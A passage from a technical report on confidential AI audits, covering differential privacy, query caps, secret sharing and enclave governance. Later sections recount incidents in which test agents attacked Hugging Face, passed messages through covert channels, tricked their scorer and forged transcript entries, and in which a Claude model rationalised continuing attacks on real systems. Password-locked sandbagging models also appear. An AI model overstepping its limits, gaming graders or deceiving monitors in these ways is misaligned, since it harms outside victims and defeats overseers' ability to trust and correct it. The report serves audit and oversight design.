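Differential privacy works for records about people because the auditor needs to know about the group but not about any one member. To hide a fact about a whole model, however, the method would have to give nearly the same results for that model as for any other. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, if a dangerous model failed the audit half the time, a safe one would have to fail at least 45% of the time, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from the result.

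Noise that hides individual records also does not protect a model's architecture, because properties such as its width do not depend on any single record. If an auditor needs to know whether a model has a dangerous capability, noise can only make the auditor less sure of the answer, so the parties have to decide who will receive it.

Differential privacy can still protect other things in an AI audit, such as customers' conversations or the people whose data trained the model. It could also protect individual test questions. Replacing one question changes the number of right answers by at most one, so on a 1,000-question test, an auditor could publish that number with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a typical error of only 1.4 questions.

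### Limits on what leaves an audit

The simplest way to limit what a score reveals is to round it. If a model answers 940 of 1,000 questions correctly, its score of 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 points from chance alone. Rounding to the nearest whole percent changes a score by at most half a point, so the auditor loses little information. This adds little privacy for the developer, because the result shrinks only from about ten bits to seven. Rounding to the nearest ten percent removes about three more bits, but the auditor can then no longer distinguish 86% from 94%, because both become 90%.

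Rounding is more misleading when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests. Suppose one model refuses 9,960 of 10,000 dangerous requests and another refuses 9,999. Both refusal rates round to 100%, although the first model complied 40 times as often.

A pass/fail threshold reduces the audit result to one bit. Suppose a model passes if it complies with at most 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Models that complied with none and with 10 receive the same pass, and a model whose true failure rate is 1.5% has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. Anyone who sees only the pass cannot tell whether the result was close or whether next year's model is worse.

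A fail result alone also gives little help to the people who have to fix the problem. The parties could instead release a separate score for each of ten categories, such as cyberattacks and biology, which would show which safeguard is weak without revealing any question or reply. With 100 questions in each category, the scores would reveal at most 67 bits of information.

Thresholds also stop hiding the exact score if the auditor can keep changing them. An auditor who chooses each threshold based on the previous result can work out a score to the nearest percent in seven tests. The developer therefore has to insist on a fixed threshold or count every attempt.

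Query caps limit the number of attempts, but they also make rare failures harder to find. If an auditor sends 1,000 requests and sees no harmful reply, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still give up to 3,000 harmful replies daily. With a cap of 100 requests, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 3%. An auditor needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000.

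Caps on requests per account restrict auditors more than distillers. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. A cap of 1,000 requests per account would not have stopped the average account, but it would severely limit an honest auditor working under a real name. A developer could reasonably give a known auditor a much higher cap, especially if the replies stay inside an enclave.

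Delayed release removes no information, but it helps when a secret loses value with time, as an architecture does once competitors have found something better. The auditor keeps the test's full statistical power but may lose the chance to follow up, because the developer may have withdrawn or changed the model by the time anyone can examine the details. Delay makes little sense for findings that people need in order to protect themselves. The parties could publish the pass or fail result immediately and release the transcripts later.

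Human reviewers can make judgments that a fixed rule cannot, such as noticing that a reply contains a customer's name or a working recipe for a poison. But reading a thousand replies of 500 tokens each, or roughly 375,000 words, would take about 25 hours at 250 words a minute. Reviewers would also probably miss a secret that a malicious program had encoded in ordinary wording.

Reviewers can distort the results too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 replies are dangerous, and the reviewer withholds ten of them as too hazardous to share. The auditor sees ten dangerous replies among 990, so the failure rate appears to be about 1% when it is 2%. The simplest remedy is to calculate the score before the review and publish the number of replies withheld. If the reviewer works for the developer, the auditor also has to worry about what the reviewer learns from the questions.

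### When a refusal is an answer

Withholding an audit result can reveal it. If a developer publishes every pass but no fails, people will soon assume that any unpublished result is a fail. A limit on queries can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. Carlini and colleagues considered capping certain queries to stop outsiders from measuring a model's width, and noted that a cap based on the actual width would reveal the width.

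Zero-knowledge proofs have a less obvious version of this problem. If a provider serves a floating-point model but proves an integer version, the two sometimes disagree, which leaves some honest answers without a proof. Song observes that they tend to disagree on long texts and where two or more tokens are almost equally likely. If they disagreed on 6.8% of one-token answers, the lower of the two rates that Solberg reported for FlashProve, about 68 of 1,000 questions would have no proof. The pattern of missing proofs would suggest where the hidden model had come close to giving a different answer.

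Much rarer failures also leak information if somebody sends enough requests. Song considers a provider that fails to prove one honest answer in about a million ($2^{-20}$). After $2^{20}$ requests, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Whether a proof fails depends on numbers inside the model, so an observer who suspects that the provider is using a particular model could check whether that model would fail on the same request. A missing proof therefore reveals information about the model even if every proof the provider produces is perfectly zero-knowledge.

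Song allows enough rounding error that an honest calculation always passes. This works only if the software's rounding error stays within the stated limits. With one default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the error exceeded these limits in 2,268 of 3,024 checks on two kinds of layer in a small Qwen model, by a factor of up to 31. The provider therefore has to match the limits to the software settings it uses.

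Declaring a general outage when a proof fails would still leak information, because the outage would depend on the same hidden numbers. The provider can safely declare an outage for reasons unrelated to those numbers, such as a power cut or a bug that engineers found in separate tests. Song's design also releases proofs at fixed times, even when they are ready early, so that their timing does not reveal how hard an answer was to prove.

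The developer and the auditor have to agree, before either sees any results, on the reasons for which any result can be withheld. Neither should be able to add a reason afterwards.

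## Flow governance: who can approve, change or stop a computation

Suppose a developer and an auditor agree that only a pass or a fail will leave the enclave. A month after the audit, the system's administrator could change the program to also release the full replies, add a competitor to the recipients, or raise the query cap from 1,000 to a million. None of the other four components prevents this. The enclave still hides its inputs from the operator, the commitments still match and the proofs are still valid, but the limit on what leaves the enclave was part of the program that was changed. Trask and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a flow can have privacy and verification for both inputs and outputs and still leave open who has the authority to modify it.

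Attestation reveals a change to an enclave's code only if somebody checks again after the change. In their account of the Gemini evaluation, Trask and colleagues consider an enclave whose software accepts remote logins. An administrator could wait until both parties had checked the code's fingerprint, then log in and edit the code. Enclave software therefore has to block remote logins, so that changing the program requires starting a new one with a new fingerprint. Control then depends on who can approve a fingerprint and who holds the keys to the data the program needs.

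### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six can open the cabinet but any five cannot. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Additive secret sharing, which the three laboratories used for their incident counts, doesn't help because it needs all eleven pieces.

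Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose three people want to share the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. They work modulo 11, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

$$q(x) = 5 + 3x \pmod{11}.$$

The secret is the value of the line at $x = 0$. The three holders receive the line's values at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 8, 0 and 3.

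Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret. Between their points the line goes from 8 to 0, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The secret is one step back from 8, so it is 8 − 3 = 5. Holders 1 and 3 see a change of −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 5.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. The share 8 fits the lines 5 + 3x, 6 + 2x and 7 + x, and exactly one line fits it for each of the eleven possible secrets. If the dealer picked the slope at random, all eleven secrets are equally likely.

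To require $k$ holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with $k - 1$ random coefficients:

$$q(x) = D + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \cdots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p,$$

where $D$ is the secret and $p$ is a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Any $k$ shares determine the curve, and $k - 1$ shares leave every secret equally likely. Some holders can also receive more than one share. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. The president has three and can sign alone, a vice-president has two, and other executives have one each.

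### From a key to a computation

Shamir imagined a signing machine that accepts any three of the executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Anyone who tampered with the machine could keep the key. The key to a model's weights has the same weakness, because whoever assembles it can decrypt the weights and do anything with them. The people who hold parts of the key need a way to use it without giving anyone the whole key.

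Multi-party computation (MPC) is one way to compute on secrets without revealing them, because the holders can calculate with their shares. Suppose three holders share the number 5 using the line 5 + 3x, working modulo 11. Their shares, at x = 1, 2 and 3, are 8, 0 and 3. They also share the number 2 using the line 2 + 4x, which gives them 6, 10 and 3. Each holder adds its two shares, and the results are 3, 10 and 6. These lie on a line that equals 7 at x = 0, which is the sum of the two secrets.

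Multiplication takes more cooperation. All three holders have to take part, because the product of two straight lines is a curve that takes three points to determine. *NOMAI* (2026), which describes a system for training models with hidden weights, explains that the holders then need an extra step to turn the result back into a straight line. Otherwise each further multiplication would require more holders.

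A holder who objects to a computation can refuse to take part, and if too few holders remain, the computation stops. But MPC takes minutes per token for a large model, so it is currently better suited to small jobs such as signing a document. In a *threshold signature* scheme, a large enough group of holders can sign together without anyone seeing the whole signing key.

For a large model, the parties can use a *key release policy*, like the one in the Weight Custody Manifest, to unlock the weights only for approved software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service sign the policy. When a server requests the key, the service sends it a single-use challenge. The server has to return an attestation tied to that challenge, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The service then encrypts the key so that only the enclave that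 answered can read it.

As with any attested program, somebody has to check that the approved software cannot export the weights. Whoever controls the key service might also ignore the policy, so several parties need to share control of it.

*Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) describes a key-management service for digital identity wallets. Several enclaves each hold a share of a master key and release that share only to software on a list of approved versions. The wallet program collects enough shares to rebuild the key inside its own enclave. No single operator can release the key, but somebody still has to decide which versions go on the list.

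*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes how members approve code changes in Microsoft's software for shared services in enclaves. One member proposes a new version of the code, the other members vote, and a short program called the constitution determines whether the proposal has passed. The default is a strict majority. In an example from Microsoft's *Governance*, three of four equal members have to agree. Members can also write a constitution that gives some of them a veto or sets different thresholds for different actions. They sign their votes, and the system records them unencrypted so that others can audit them.

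The members can also vote to change the constitution, if it allows this. An auditor's veto over new code should therefore cover amendments too, or the other members could vote to remove it.

### The life of one evaluation

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic jointly approved a small test in 2024. The Gemini evaluation followed a similar procedure. With a few additions, it gives six steps:

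1. **Proposal.** The developer and the auditor upload mock versions of the model and the questions, which have the right format but invented contents. The auditor uses them to write the test code and submits it with policies on what goes in, what comes out and when the code may run. *Either side can decline.*
2. **Review.** Each side reads the other's code. If part of the code is secret, its owner can black it out, and software checks that the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. *Either side can reject the code.*
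3. **Approval.** Both sides check the enclave's attestation and sign the exact code they reviewed. The enclave will not run it without both approvals. *Either side can withhold its signature.*
4. **Run.** The enclave decrypts the weights and questions and runs the test. *The party that hosts the enclave can switch it off.* That is the host's only special privilege.
5. **Release.** The results go to the recipients that both sides chose when they submitted the code. *Nobody should have a veto here.*
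6. **Expiry.** The enclave deletes what remains and shuts down. *Either side can prevent another run*, because it would need both approvals again.

A veto at the fifth step would let the developer see the result and block it only if it was bad. A milder version of this problem arises when the developer hosts the enclave, because it could shut the enclave down if it suspected the test was going badly, then blame a fault. The parties can agree in advance to publish every interrupted run, which makes a fault that helps the developer look suspicious.

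Longer evaluations need permission that expires without anyone's cooperation. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the enclave must renew its permission at regular intervals, or else stop serving and wipe the key. But the specification's example software only records that this has happened, so whoever deploys the system has to ensure that the key is actually erased from memory.

The veto at the review step was weaker in practice than the procedure suggests, because some of the code ran without outside inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it. To make all the code open to inspection, Google would have had to rewrite parts of Gemini's software to use only functions from open-source libraries, and the team judged this too much work for the project. An auditor can refuse such conditions, but the audit may then not happen.

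A veto also helps only if its holders understand what they are approving. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, describes interviews and workshops with AI laboratories, NGOs and policy advisers between 2021 and 2023. The main difficulties were organisational, such as uncertainty about how the system would enforce a policy and what its security guarantees meant. The designer's prototypes let people without technical training follow a request through approval and vote on it without seeing the secret data.

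### Choosing the holders and the threshold

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research lost the result of its own election, as Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held part of the key to the votes, and the association required all three parts for decryption so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, who in 1991 had co-invented a method for keeping shared keys safe over long periods, lost his part, and nobody could decrypt the votes.

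The association decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 rule. This survives one lost key, but it also allows two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested 3-of-5 instead. That would stop two colluding trustees and survive two lost keys, though the association would have to find two more trustees.

The table compares unanimity with majority rule. The last column assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their share.

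| Rule | Holders needed to act | Holders needed to block | Lost shares it survives | Chance of a permanent lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| Majority, 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Unanimity, 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 23% |
| Majority, 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% |

Majority rule works well for election trustees, who all want the same thing, but less well when the parties sharing control have opposing interests. Suppose a developer, an auditor and a regulator share control of an audit under a 2-of-3 rule. The auditor and the regulator could unlock the weights without the developer, and the developer and the regulator could rewrite the test without the auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor has much reason to accept this, so an audit of secret weights with secret questions usually needs to give both a veto.

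Two organisations can each hold a veto without being locked out if one person loses a key. They split the key into two additive parts, both of which are needed, and each organisation takes one. Each organisation then uses Shamir's scheme to divide its part among three of its own officers, any two of whom can act. If each officer has a 5% risk of losing their share, the chance of a lockout is about 1.4%, compared with almost 10% with one officer on each side.

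These figures assume the holders act independently. Three employees of one company may all follow the same instructions, so in practice they may be one holder. In the Gemini evaluation, the enclave's protection depended on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than it would a developer that used another company's cloud.

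Collusion is also hard to detect. Two holders in a 2-of-3 scheme can privately combine their shares to rebuild the key, and the third may never find out. The wallet design makes collusion harder by keeping the shares inside enclaves, where the operators cannot read them.

A government can force holders to cooperate. If three of five holders live in one country, its courts could order them to hand over their shares and keep the order secret. With at most two holders in any country, no single government could reach the threshold this way or block the group. If all five holders had to agree, any government with one holder in its territory could block the group. But if the developer is in its territory and has its own copy of the weights, a government can demand them from the developer without needing any shares.

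### Emergencies and departures

Requiring unanimity also slows the response when something goes wrong. If researchers publish an attack on the chips protecting an evaluation, waiting for every holder to answer could expose the weights and the questions. But an emergency power to change the code would let whoever declared the emergency avoid the review. The parties can instead let any holder pause the system and require the usual approvals to change or restart it.

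*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes some emergency decisions based on evidence, without a human administrator having to act. The system divides secrets among enclaves of different types, since a flaw in one chip design often doesn't affect another. With four enclaves, it can tolerate one that an attacker controls. If a chip maker publishes a signed notice that a version is unsafe, the other enclaves check the notice and remove the affected ones from the group. This gives chip makers the power to remove members of the group by publishing a notice.

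Even a routine software update changes the program's fingerprint, so the old approvals no longer apply. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists organisations' updating their software at different times as one of the practical problems OpenMined has faced. In Microsoft's framework, approving a new code version cancels all other open proposals, presumably because members voted on them with the old code in mind.

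Restarting a system after a failure can undo decisions. If more than half of a service's servers fail, Microsoft's framework can restart the service from saved records, but the most recent ones may be missing. The restarted service has a new identity, so users can tell that it was restarted. If the missing records include questions that the system had already answered in an audit, the auditor gets back part of the query cap or privacy budget it had used. The members also have to combine their shares of a recovery key to read the encrypted records. By default, all the original members must take part, according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*. The cryptographers' election failed because it had the same rule.

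When a holder leaves, the others need to make that person's share useless. They can do this without changing the secret by adding a random line that passes through zero to the shares. In the earlier example, the shares were 8, 0 and 3. Adding the line 4x, which has the values 4, 8 and 1, changes them to 1, 8 and 4. These lie on the line 5 + 7x, so the secret is still 5. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would have 8 and 8, and would wrongly calculate the secret as 8.

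Xu and colleagues refresh shares in this way at regular intervals, because a stolen share otherwise remains useful forever. An attacker then has to steal enough shares between two refreshes. But if two of the three holders leave and keep their old shares, they can still recover the secret, because they have enough old shares to meet the threshold. The remaining group would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key, and even that wouldn't help if the former holders had kept a copy of the old encrypted file.

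### Sharing control of a model

Joint control can last well beyond a single audit. Groups that pool resources to build a model could use joint control to share the profits. Bluemke and colleagues also suggest it where interests may differ, such as those of the public and a company that wants to sell the model. A company could show that it obeys a law by sharing control with an outside body, which would then know when and how the model was used. Researchers' access to particularly sensitive models could require approval from several parties, such as funders and groups that represent vulnerable people.

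Owners of training data could use the same tools to bargain with developers. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a consortium that lets a developer use its data only if the developer shares information about safety problems and accidents. The consortium would have to keep the data itself and give the developer access only through a restricted interface, because a developer who could copy the data could ignore the consortium's later demands.

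The same problem arises with the weights. If any partner has a full copy, it can leave the group and sell the model without the others. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) tries to prevent this by having each participant train and run only a few layers, so that the whole model is never in one place. A participant could still collect all the layers over time by leaving and rejoining under different names, so the system keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers.

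Suppose a model has two parts. The first multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so an input of 1 gives 30. The participants pick a random number, say 2, multiply the first weight by it, divide the second weight by it, and then throw the number away. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, and the model still gives 30. Someone who copied the first part before the change and the second part afterwards would have 6 and 2.5, which give 15. The real system does this with random matrices.

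Long and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower to answer and used 10% more GPU memory. An attacker who collected parts from different times and retrained them to work together needed at least 60% as much training data as training a model from scratch would.

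The method assumes that each participant, or group of colluding participants, controls only a small fraction of the machines. That may be true of a project with hundreds of volunteers, but if three companies each ran a third of the model, they could combine their parts and each keep a full copy. A single participant could also train a rival model on the shared model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

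### Copies outside the scheme

Most developers do not train their models this way, so they have the complete weights before anyone asks them to share control. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights, divides the key among itself, an auditor and a regulator, and promises to delete the original. The auditor and regulator can check that the encrypted file is correct and that all three parties are needed to open it, but they cannot check that the developer has deleted every other copy. If a backup remains on another server, the developer can run the model without their approval.

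An unencrypted copy of the model left with the company matters little in a double-blind evaluation, which only has to stop each side from getting what belongs to the other. But if a regulator wants a veto over whether the company can use the model at all, a single forgotten backup can defeat it, because the company can run an unencrypted copy even after the key shares are refreshed or the key is revoked.

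Each backup copy of the model that the partners keep gives someone another chance to use it without permission. But if they keep only the encrypted copy and then lose too many key shares, they lose the model, just as the cryptographers lost their votes.

People who share a key can more reliably control something that others have to recognise. For example, an auditor, a regulator and a developer could share the key that signs a model's safety certificate, and issue certificates that last for a month. The auditor and regulator could not stop the developer from running a hidden copy of the model, but they could refuse to renew its certificate. Customers who insisted on a current certificate would then stop using the model, though the developer could still use it internally.

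## Fixed questions and open-ended investigation

When a developer and an auditor sign the exact code an enclave will run, they decide before the audit begins what it can reveal. This works for a *pre-specified* audit, which computes an agreed function, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, and returns the result. In an *exploratory* audit, the investigator reads some of the material, notices something odd and decides what to look at next.

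A routine test can unexpectedly turn into an exploratory audit. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff investigated and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A program that returned only the agents' scores would not have revealed these actions.

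Most privacy tools suit pre-specified audits better than open-ended investigations. Reviewers can approve a program only after somebody has written it, and a zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement to prove. The parties can cap the size of a result if they know what form it will take, but nobody knows in advance how much an investigator must read to understand a strange event. Under differential privacy, every query uses up part of a privacy budget, and an investigator who follows hunches will use some of it on queries that turn up nothing.

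### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored their work. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the access they had.

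METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. To answer that question, METR had an AI model search the agents' transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, for signs of deception. This search missed the most technically impressive concealment. METR found it only in follow-up work, when it noticed that some agents had forged parts of their own transcripts. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST" because a background process the agent had set up ran a hidden command in its place. METR then wrote a new search for this kind of tampering and found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

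If METR had instead written a program beforehand to count hacking commands in the transcripts, the program would have treated forged entries as genuine, and a proof that it had run correctly would still have been valid. The forgeries METR found were small tests that would hardly have changed the count, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

A search for agents that had deleted messages found no successful deletions, but it unexpectedly revealed that agents were also communicating by editing the labels on stored files. METR's search for alternative channels had missed this one.

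METR also discovered that its data was incomplete. It picked messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the random sample showed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | About 80, later about 285 | No sample taken yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | METR could trace 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | METR could trace about 99 of 100 messages |

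After the second visit, OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then gave METR a much larger set. METR first learned of the forged commands from this larger set, which also showed that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent. METR had taken it for a stage in the agents' plan.

The investigators had access to the agents' raw reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms of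 the investigation and say whether anything important was missing.

Investigators can learn more if they can rerun the model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, after its researchers restarted the models from points in the middle of the incidents and edited the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue.

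Preparing for outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find a fourth incident. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it came across a batch that its first scan had missed, which contained the incident.

### What queries alone can miss

The amount of access an auditor needs was already in dispute before these incidents. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

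- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token.
- **White-box access** opens the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

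Their main argument against relying on queries is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they can easily miss a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. Auditors who can only query a finished product also can't test the model and its filters separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that someone could remove.

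With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. Some of these inputs look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Auditors can also examine the model's activations. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by echoing their politics. Querying the chatbot could only produce examples of it echoing or not echoing them. If a classifier could not predict from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to the user's stated politics.

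Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge may remain. Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training, or *fine-tuning*, on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore measure what dangerous knowledge someone who stole the model, or a customer with fine-tuning access, could get from it.

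*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, notes that this carries less risk than stronger access, and argues that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee is too strong for a model that can recognise a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that deliberately did badly on tests and another team tried to identify them. A password restored the models' full performance, so an auditor without it could calculate a model's score perfectly and still badly underestimate its ability.

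Later evidence only partly supports Casper and colleagues. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and asked it to find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in 56 models. The investigator did best with black-box techniques that used a second model to generate varied inputs, and less well with tools for inspecting or changing the models' internals. This weakens the claim that auditors need to look inside a model, but still supports letting them explore, because the investigator worked over many turns before reaching its conclusion. A fixed list of questions or a tight query cap would have removed much of the advantage of exploring.

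Anthropic's investigation also had mixed results. Inspecting activations only weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state, and editing transcripts and rerunning the model gave clearer evidence. It also helped that Anthropic could review the training data and run a training experiment, which an outside auditor could not have done with queries alone. The review found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but the experiment showed that adding exercises in good behaviour reduced it.

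Documents can reveal weaknesses in the tests. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models and an internal critique of that report. It also provided written answers and let METR interview key employees. In a review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic about how well its alignment tests could find problems, partly because the model might have detected that it was being tested. Proving that Anthropic had calculated the test results correctly would not have settled this disagreement.

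Casper and colleagues propose *de facto white-box access*, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is difficult because some analyses can reveal the weights. Sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct them. A developer therefore needs a way to object to a particular request, and someone has to decide whether the objection is reasonable.

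### Writing questions on mock data

Auditors can ask more varied questions if they are allowed to write code on mock data, as they do before an enclave evaluation. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a simpler *remote query* workflow, in which the owner keeps the real model or records on its own server. The auditor writes a program using a mock version and sends it to the owner with an explanation. If the owner approves, the server runs the program on the real version and the auditor downloads the answer.

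OpenMined compares this remote workflow with the US government's secure research centres, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside and write their analysis on a secure computer. After they leave, an employee reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the output. The remote workflow keeps the review, but researchers don't have to travel. It is also more flexible than an ordinary API, whose owner has to build a new function whenever researchers want to ask a new type of question.

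The same workflow can combine data from several owners. For example, a film service has records of what it recommended at midnight but not of whether its customers slept badly afterwards. If another company has sleep records, both companies can put their data into an enclave, and each can veto any question.

However, mock data contains only what its maker thought to include. If every command in a set of mock transcripts is followed by its genuine output, an auditor has no reason to write code that looks for forged outputs. The auditor might discover the problem after an unexpected result on the real data, but would then need approval for another program. If each review takes one working day, 40 successive follow-up questions would take eight weeks.

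Auditors also shouldn't substitute synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, for real data. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of whether algorithms disadvantage particular groups. Synthetic data tended to hide the differences between groups. Totals protected by differential privacy let auditors measure those differences accurately but not investigate their causes. Zaccour and colleagues consider remote analysis of the real data a reasonable compromise and recommend publishing totals as well.

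The owner's right to refuse is a more serious limit. Beers and Toner report that owners could approve or deny every research question in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025. A refusal is understandable if the answer would expose customers, but an owner could also refuse to avoid embarrassment. Beers and Toner suggest laws requiring companies to allow important research they would rather decline. The owner and auditor could also approve a class of questions at once, such as any count covering at least 1,000 users, so the auditor could follow up on a result without waiting for another review.

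### Widening access in stages

Under *staged access*, an auditor starts with limited information and receives more if a test raises concern. For example, an enclave could first release only the number of dangerous replies among 1,000. If more than ten were dangerous, it would release 50 replies chosen at random to two named auditors. If the auditors found a pattern they could not explain, they could examine the model at the developer's offices. Both sides would approve these rules before the test, so the developer could not block the next stage after seeing a bad result.

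The Hugging Face investigation widened in a similar way, but OpenAI decided when. After the first visit, METR proposed a broader set of data and offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go without it to save time, and provided the larger set only after the random samples had shown how much was missing. METR also admits that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Still, an auditor with a guaranteed right to the next stage would have less reason to worry about the developer's reaction.

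Anthropic's agreement with METR fixed more of this in advance. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. The investigation lasts eight weeks, and any extension needs Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

Random samples make good triggers because they reveal little and are hard to prepare for. If a tenth of the messages came from agents whose transcripts were missing, a sample of 30 would include at least one such message about 96% of the time. But a trigger responds only to what somebody decided to measure. Counting dangerous replies would not have led auditors to the forged commands, so they should also be able to read a few random transcripts when a model passes.

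The same idea can make a fixed test less predictable. Suppose an auditor commits to a pool of 10,000 questions and the developer commits to its model. Each side then commits to a secret random number. Both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which 500 questions the model must answer. Neither side can steer the choice as long as the other picked its number at random. If 1,000 questions had leaked to the developer, only about 50 of them would probably appear in the test. Even if the developer saw every question its model answered, the pool would last for 20 audits without repeating one.

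Random selection gives broader coverage, but somebody still has to write all 10,000 questions beforehand. An adaptive program chooses each question based on the last answer. For instance, if a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the program might ask again while posing as a chemistry student. The parties can review and approve such a program, but it can only pursue lines of questioning that its author anticipated.

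### An AI inspector in a sealed environment

An AI inspector could follow unexpected leads without showing them to anyone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a model and confirm complex facts about it without leaking secrets. Inside an enclave, the inspector could read the weights, transcripts and internal documents, run its own experiments and then release a short conclusion. If it answered "yes", "no" or "unclear" to each of seven questions, its answers would reveal at most about 11 bits, however much it had read. Scher and Thiergart say the idea depends on favourable developments in AI.

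Investigators already need AI because there is so much material to read. Many of METR's 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

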